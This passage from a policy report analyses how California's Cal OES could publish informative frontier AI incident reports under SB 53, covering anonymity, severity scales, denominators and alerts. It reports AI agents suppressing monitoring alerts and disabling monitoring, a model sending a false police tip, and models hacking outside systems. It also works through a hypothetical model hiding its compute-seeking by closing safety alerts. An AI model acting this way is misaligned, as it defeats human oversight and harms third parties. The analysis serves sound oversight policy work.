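| Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records | No. They would not have known which company to write to, and OpenAI could have deleted some records by January |
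| California opened an investigation of OpenAI | No, though it might have prompted questions to every developer |
| California served a subpoena on OpenAI | No. A subpoena needs a recipient and a subject |
| California sued OpenAI | No. The state had to compare one company's promises with its conduct |
| California's government recommended wider incident reporting | Possibly, if the total had looked surprisingly high or low |

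The original report could have prompted more of these steps. Cal OES could probably have passed it to Bonta, who could then have opened an investigation and served a subpoena without an announcement. Officials sometimes start work quietly. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a newsletter's summary of a Politico article, quotes Bonta as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", well before he announced the investigation. It is less clear whether the other states' attorneys general could have seen the report.

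Anonymity in the annual report therefore wouldn't prevent enforcement, and a lawsuit would reveal the company's name. Its main drawback is that the public, seeing only a total, could not tell whether the state had investigated thoroughly in private or not at all. Once people knew that OpenAI was responsible, however, they could ask why Cal OES had not required a report and what the Attorney General planned to do.

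### Whether consequences discourage candour

Being named did not stop OpenAI from publishing information after the attack. In September it disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. In early October it reported that agents it used internally had suppressed monitoring alerts and turned monitoring off. A month later it published research which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. However, a company already under investigation may gain by disclosing bad news before the state does.

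But California then used some of these disclosures against OpenAI. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the lawsuit cites both the October report on monitoring and the research. Lawyers at other AI companies will have noticed that a company that found the same problem in its own agents and kept quiet would have given the state less to quote. OpenAI told Boone that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

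The state and OpenAI disagree about how candid the company has been in private. The state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. If the allegation is true, it could mean that the threat of a lawsuit made the company more guarded. It could equally mean that a voluntary approach would have produced even less, since the figure of 80 came to light only through the investigation. This case alone can't settle the question, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have disclosed if it had never been named.

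Denmark dealt with the problem by requiring people to file reports but restricting how officials could use them. California could similarly bar the state from using a company's timely incident report as evidence in a penalty case about the same incident. The Attorney General could still sue using logs, witnesses and public statements. Companies would have less reason to write vaguely, and the public would lose little because it never sees the reports. The rule would need exceptions like Denmark's, so that a company could not escape responsibility for reckless conduct by reporting it.

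### Which form of publication suits which use

Readers use incident information for different purposes, some of which don't require company names. The table covers cases where the published information is accurate and readers can't identify the companies in the anonymous forms.

| Use | Named reports | De-identified accounts | Aggregate figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting trends | Good if companies detect and count incidents in the same way | Poor if the authority publishes only some accounts | Good if definitions stay the same and there is a denominator |
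| Learning causes | Good if companies don't withhold the written account, as some carmakers do | Good, and companies may be more candid | Limited to broad categories |
| Comparing companies | Possible, but misleading without a denominator and similar monitoring | Not possible | Not possible |
| Checking claims | Readers can compare an incident with that company's promises | Readers can check only claims about the whole industry, such as that a type of failure never happens | The same, with less detail |
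| Assigning responsibility | The public can see who was involved and whether officials act | Only officials with the original report can do this | Only officials with the original report can do this |
| Urgent warning | Customers know which product to stop using, but attackers may learn where to look | Other developers can check their own systems, but customers can't tell whether they are affected | Too vague, and too late if annual |

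## What an informative frontier AI incident report would contain

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, CalMatters (2025) suggested that the annual report might clarify how capable AI models are of attacking infrastructure or acting without human direction. Readers would learn little about either from totals for the four legal categories. To make the report more informative, Cal OES has to decide which facts to collect about each incident and which it can safely publish.

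A report's contents should depend on its purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, lists the policy goal as one of seven dimensions of an incident reporting system. Legislators mostly need counts, which are easy to produce, while developers need narratives, which take skilled editing. With only a few incidents a year, Cal OES could produce both.

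### The OECD's common form

The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has published the most detailed template. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 of 88 criteria drawn from four existing resources, including a database of AI incidents and a portal for product recalls. Seven of the 29 are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, information about who submitted the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm.

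Cal OES could publish five of these seven without naming a company and keep the other two, the submitter's details and the supporting material, in its files. Many of the fields offer fixed options, which make incidents easier to compare. Perset and colleagues argue that countries should agree on a form now because aligning their systems later would be costly.

The form is less suited to frontier developers. Anyone can use it to report an incident involving any kind of AI, so it has no field for how the developer discovered the problem or how long that took. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may need extra guidelines to get information about causes and mitigations from people with privileged access. Nearly all the mandatory reports under SB 53 come from people with that access.

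*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025) proposes a standard set of components for mandatory reports that would also guide voluntary and citizen reports. Cal OES could then easily compare a developer's account with a victim's. However, a new kind of failure may not fit the options on a standard form. After a May workshop with more than 400 participants, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still listed evidence collection and information sharing as areas for future work. Cal OES would be wise to fix a few core fields and leave room for free text.

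### Categories and severity

SB 53's categories determine whether a company must report, but they do not describe failures very well. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, has a more helpful definition. In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the operator's ability to oversee it. An agent that follows an attacker's instructions does not count. Hoefer notes that a control incident needs no victim outside the developer, and that the guidance has a separate category for near misses.

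Cal OES could classify each incident by legal category and by type of failure. The legal categories would help legislators judge the law, and the failure types would help engineers. But two sets of small counts are easier to trace to companies than one, so the office might have to publish them separately.

The OECD form has five severity levels: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. A hazard could plausibly lead to harm, while an incident has already caused some. A model that hid its activity without hurting anyone would be a hazard, and a loss of control that broke a worker's wrist would be an incident. Readers who treat the levels as a ranking will think the broken wrist is worse than a near miss that could have killed thousands.

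An informative report would list actual harm and plausible harm in separate columns. Estimating plausible harm takes judgement, and a developer has a reason to call its own near miss minor, so Cal OES staff should make that estimate themselves and publish the criteria they use.

### How long it took, and who noticed

An AI model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. According to Hoefer, the company detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The delay in detection was due to weak monitoring, and the much shorter delay that followed was the time taken to notify the victim. SB 53's form requires only "the date" of an incident, so Cal OES would also have to ask for the dates of discovery and repair. It could publish the delays in broad bands, such as under a week, a week to a month, and over a month.

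Companies may object that these figures penalize careful investigation. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached a Medicare statistics portal. The company later admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. Cal OES could measure the time to the first notice and let companies fill in the details later.

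The report should also state who noticed each incident. Legislators could have some confidence in developers' own monitoring if it caught four incidents out of five, but should have much less if victims caught that many. This information is sensitive because a victim who noticed an attack may have announced it, which would make the developer easy to identify.

It would also help to know whether each incident happened in a safety test, in internal work or in a customer's use. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous capabilities. A growing share of incidents in real use could mean that testers are missing such capabilities, or that people are using the models more.

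### Causes and repairs

A company's explanation of its own failure may be incomplete. Fischer and Presta report that the EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack insufficient and opened an investigation. GovAI recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Such investigations would give Cal OES better evidence about causes, but they take time and require outside access to sensitive systems. Until California requires them, the report should at least note whether each explanation of a cause comes from the developer, the state's review or an independent investigator.

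Companies may also give vague explanations because they fear lawsuits. GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which protect companies that report early and candidly. A badly designed safe harbour could protect a reckless company, so it makes sense to start with a pilot.

The OECD form has an optional field for the action taken, with choices such as prevention, mitigation and remediation. These choices are too broad to show another developer what to copy. GovAI would require companies to plan how to fix a failure, have someone check that they make the changes, and ensure that the lessons reach the rest of the industry. Cal OES could report how many fixes companies had promised, how many they had completed and how many someone else had checked.

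Other governments could use these findings too. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al.) expresses hope that California's experience will provide real-world evidence for federal policy, and it expects many governments to want reports of serious harm within their borders. Governments could exchange this information in confidence, but then researchers and smaller developers would not see it.

All this takes longer than counting incidents, and the report is due on 1 January. Cal OES could publish the counts then and the causes in the spring, once companies have finished investigating the previous year's last incidents. But readers could compare the two editions for clues to a company's identity.

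### Two entries for the same incident

Suppose a model runs experiments overnight for a company's chip-design team and has permission to close duplicate safety alerts. Over 40 nights, it also closes 212 genuine alerts about its own attempts to obtain more computing power. An engineer discovers this while comparing the alerts with the raw activity records, and the company reports the incident 11 days later.

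Cal OES could satisfy the law with an entry like this:

> Cal OES reviewed four critical safety incidents in 2026. In three of them, a model used deceptive techniques against its developer. Two of those three involved internal use.

A more informative entry could read:

> A model doing research for its developer had permission to close duplicate safety alerts. For one to three months, it also closed genuine alerts about its own attempts to obtain more computing power. The incident caused no injuries and affected no outside systems, but Cal OES considered it serious because the same method could have hidden an attack. Automatic monitoring missed the problem, and staff found it by comparing alerts with raw activity records. The developer reported it within 15 days. The developer blames its decision to let the model edit records that staff used to supervise it. It says it has removed that permission,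 but Cal OES has not tested the fix. This entry leaves out one technical detail for cybersecurity reasons.

Another developer would know from the second entry which permission to check, and companies unsure what counts as deception would have an example. The entry leaves out the chip-design team, the exact number of alerts and the working hours, which could identify the company but would not help anyone prevent a similar failure.

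If Cal OES adopts the strict reading of "aggregated", it can't publish the second entry. It could still combine causes across incidents: "In two of the three deception incidents, the model could edit records that staff used to supervise it." That sentence is clearly aggregated and contains the most useful lesson. This approach only works if at least two incidents share a cause.

### Finding a denominator

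Suppose developers have three reportable incidents in 10 million hours of agent use one year, and six in 60 million hours the next. The number of incidents has doubled, but the rate has fallen from 0.3 to 0.1 per million hours. If the report left out the hours of use, legislators would see only the increase in incidents.

Several measures of activity could serve as a denominator:

| Measure | Who has the figures | Main problem |
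|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Partly public; New York will register the large ones | Counts a giant and a start-up equally |
| Frontier models | Public for released models; only developers know about the rest | Incidents may involve unreleased models |
| People using AI | Developers, with public estimates | Irrelevant to incidents in internal use |
| Agent tools | Researchers can count the public ones | A tool may have one user or a million |
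| Internal deployments | Developers | Companies may count them differently, and the number may reveal research plans |
| Agent hours | Developers, or customers who run models themselves | Reveals how heavily a company relies on agents |

The public figures are the least useful. Bengio and colleagues put the number of people using leading AI systems each week at 700 million or more, but that doesn't measure how much work agents do inside the companies. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, write that people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools by early 2026. Half of the downloaded agents could operate in unconstrained environments, so counting only those would indicate risk better than counting all tools, though it still wouldn't measure how much they are used.

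Even an aggregate rate can reveal a single company's data if it covers very few companies. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the only publicly known frontier developers as of 26 January 2026 were xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was a large one. Others may have qualified without saying so, or may have qualified since. But if OpenAI had been the only large frontier developer, a rate "per large frontier developer" would have been OpenAI's own rate.

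Agent hours would be the best denominator for many incidents, but they are among the most sensitive figures to publish. If one developer accounted for 50 million of a published total of 60 million hours, its rivals could subtract their own hours from the total and estimate how much of its work it had automated. Publishing only the growth in hours would not help much, because most of the growth would be that developer's. A trusted intermediary could collect the hours, calculate the number of incidents per agent hour and publish only a rough result, such as "the rate fell by more than half".

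Cal OES can't collect the denominator for an incident rate through its incident form, because companies without incidents don't fill it in. It would have to ask every developer each year, and SB 53 does not require them to answer. Nobody has full figures for models that people download and run on their own computers, so any rate would describe the frontier developers' own operations, not AI as a whole.

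### What a report of zero incidents means

California's first report could easily contain no incidents. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the state laws. Legislators also narrowed some categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to a California Assembly analysis. A count of zero with no explanation, in the same year as dozens of publicly known escapes and intrusions, could badly mislead readers who did not know the definition.

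Even if developers reported every incident that met the definition, a count of zero would be weak evidence that such incidents are very rare. Under a Poisson model, which assumes that incidents happen independently and at a constant average rate of λ a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ).

| True average per year | Chance of a year with none |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% |
| 1 | 37% |
| 3 | 5% |
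| 5 | 0.7% |

If incidents happened at an average rate of three a year, about one year in 20 would have none, and at higher rates such years would be rarer. A year with no incidents is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of up to about three a year. This does not mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below three.

If developers report only a share p of incidents, the limit rises to 3/p, which is six a year if they report half and 15 if they report a fifth. Nobody knows the true share, so Cal OES should not present the limit of three as an estimate of the actual risk.

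Incidents may also come in groups. If one faulty model tends to cause three incidents, the limit of three applies to faulty models, and there could be up to nine incidents a year. Three years without incidents would lower the limit to about one a year if the risk stayed constant, but that seems unlikely while models are improving so fast.

A small rise in a small count, such as from three incidents one year to five the next, is poor evidence that AI has become more dangerous. If eight incidents happened at random over two equally dangerous years, the second year would have five or more of them about 36% of the time.

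If Cal OES confirmed no incidents, it could write: "Developers submitted six reports. We reviewed four, and none met the legal definition. Two await review. One developer now reports to a federal agency instead. Even if developers reported every incident, an average of up to about three a year would be consistent with this result." Readers could then see that the state had reviewed reports and how much it might have missed.

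### Combining internal-use risk summaries

An internal-use risk summary contains a company's judgement about what might happen, so authorities can't count summaries the way they count incidents. SB 53 keeps the summaries secret, so California would probably need new legislation to publish anything drawn from them. Legislators may soon have a reason to consider it, because the governor's November recommendations call for transparency into how companies automate AI research, much of which would be internal use.

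Averaging would be a poor way to combine the summaries. One company might call its risk "low", another might put it at level three of five, and a third might estimate a yearly probability. Converting these to numbers and averaging them would produce a figure with no clear meaning.

A common scale would not fully solve the problem. Suppose three companies each estimate a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year and a fourth estimates 2.1%. The average is 0.6%, which is not close to any of the four estimates. The public would care more about the chance that at least one company causes a catastrophe. If the estimates are right and the risks are independent, that chance is about 2.4%, four times the average.

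An authority could publish the lowest and highest estimates instead. This would show how much companies disagree, but the highest estimate belongs to one company, which readers may be able to identify. That company may be the most careful. If the range made it look the most dangerous, the company would have a reason to report a lower estimate next time.

Reporting changes over time avoids some of these problems, because it compares each company only with itself. The authority could write that two developers had raised their estimates since the previous year and none had lowered them. It would need to ask whether a company had changed its method, since a better test can raise an estimate even when the danger hasn't changed.

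Common weaknesses would probably be the most useful to publish. For example, an authority could report that "three of five developers do not monitor agents that other agents start" without rating developers on a shared scale, and the other developers could check their own systems. Attackers could also use this information, so the authority might warn developers privately first and publish once they had fixed the problem. Companies may also describe fewer weaknesses if they expect them to be published. A standard set of questions would make weaknesses harder to leave out.

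### Alerts between annual reports

Some warnings can't wait until January. Fischer and Presta report that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and that Google did not tell the public for nearly two months, until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it. The Frontier Model Forum calls for promptly notifying the people who can act on the information. Cal OES could send them alerts during the year, as NASA does in aviation.

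The office would need a rule for what counts as urgent. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) found no operational criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international coordination. They propose a common framework that leaves each country free to decide how to respond. Their criteria are for governments, and a warning to developers could have a lower threshold. Cal OES could send one whenever other companies probably have the same weakness and can do something about it.

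The federal guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA treats coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and informing the public as separate practices. Cal OES could also alert victims and developers first and the public later, when a detailed warning would be less useful to attackers. Early alerts will sometimes be wrong, so Cal OES should state in each one what it has confirmed and issue a correction if necessary.

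Privately warning only frontier developers would sometimes leave out other people who run the affected models. Matias and Zhang write that in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. If a weakness affects models that anyone can download, Cal OES can't contact everyone who runs them, so it would need to issue a public alert to reach them.

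### Explaining what the report leaves out

SB 53 does not require Cal OES to explain its omissions, but the office could add a short statement: "We left technical details out of two of the four incidents, one because they would reveal a trade secret and the other because they would expose a weakness the developer has not yet fixed. We will review that second decision in June."

The reason for an omission can reveal information. If Cal OES cites national security for a single incident, readers may guess that the developer has a defence contract. To avoid this, the office could publish one combined list of reasons for the whole year. It should also give a separate count of incidents it leaves out completely, so that readers do not mistake the published total for the full one.

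Readers would still have to trust the office's explanation, so an independent reviewer should compare the original reports with the published version. There are so few incidents that the reviewer could check every omission. Two recent California laws could help the state find a reviewer. According to the Governor of California, SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Cal OES would need to exclude anyone who also works for a developer, since they would have a conflict of interest.

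SB 53 does not list private reviewers among those who may receive incident reports. It allows Cal OES to send the reports to the Legislature, so legislative staff could do the first review without a change in the law. They would need technical advice to judge claims about trade secrets and cybersecurity. They could then publish a short finding with the number of omissions they checked, the number they thought the law justified, and whether Cal OES had restored the rest.
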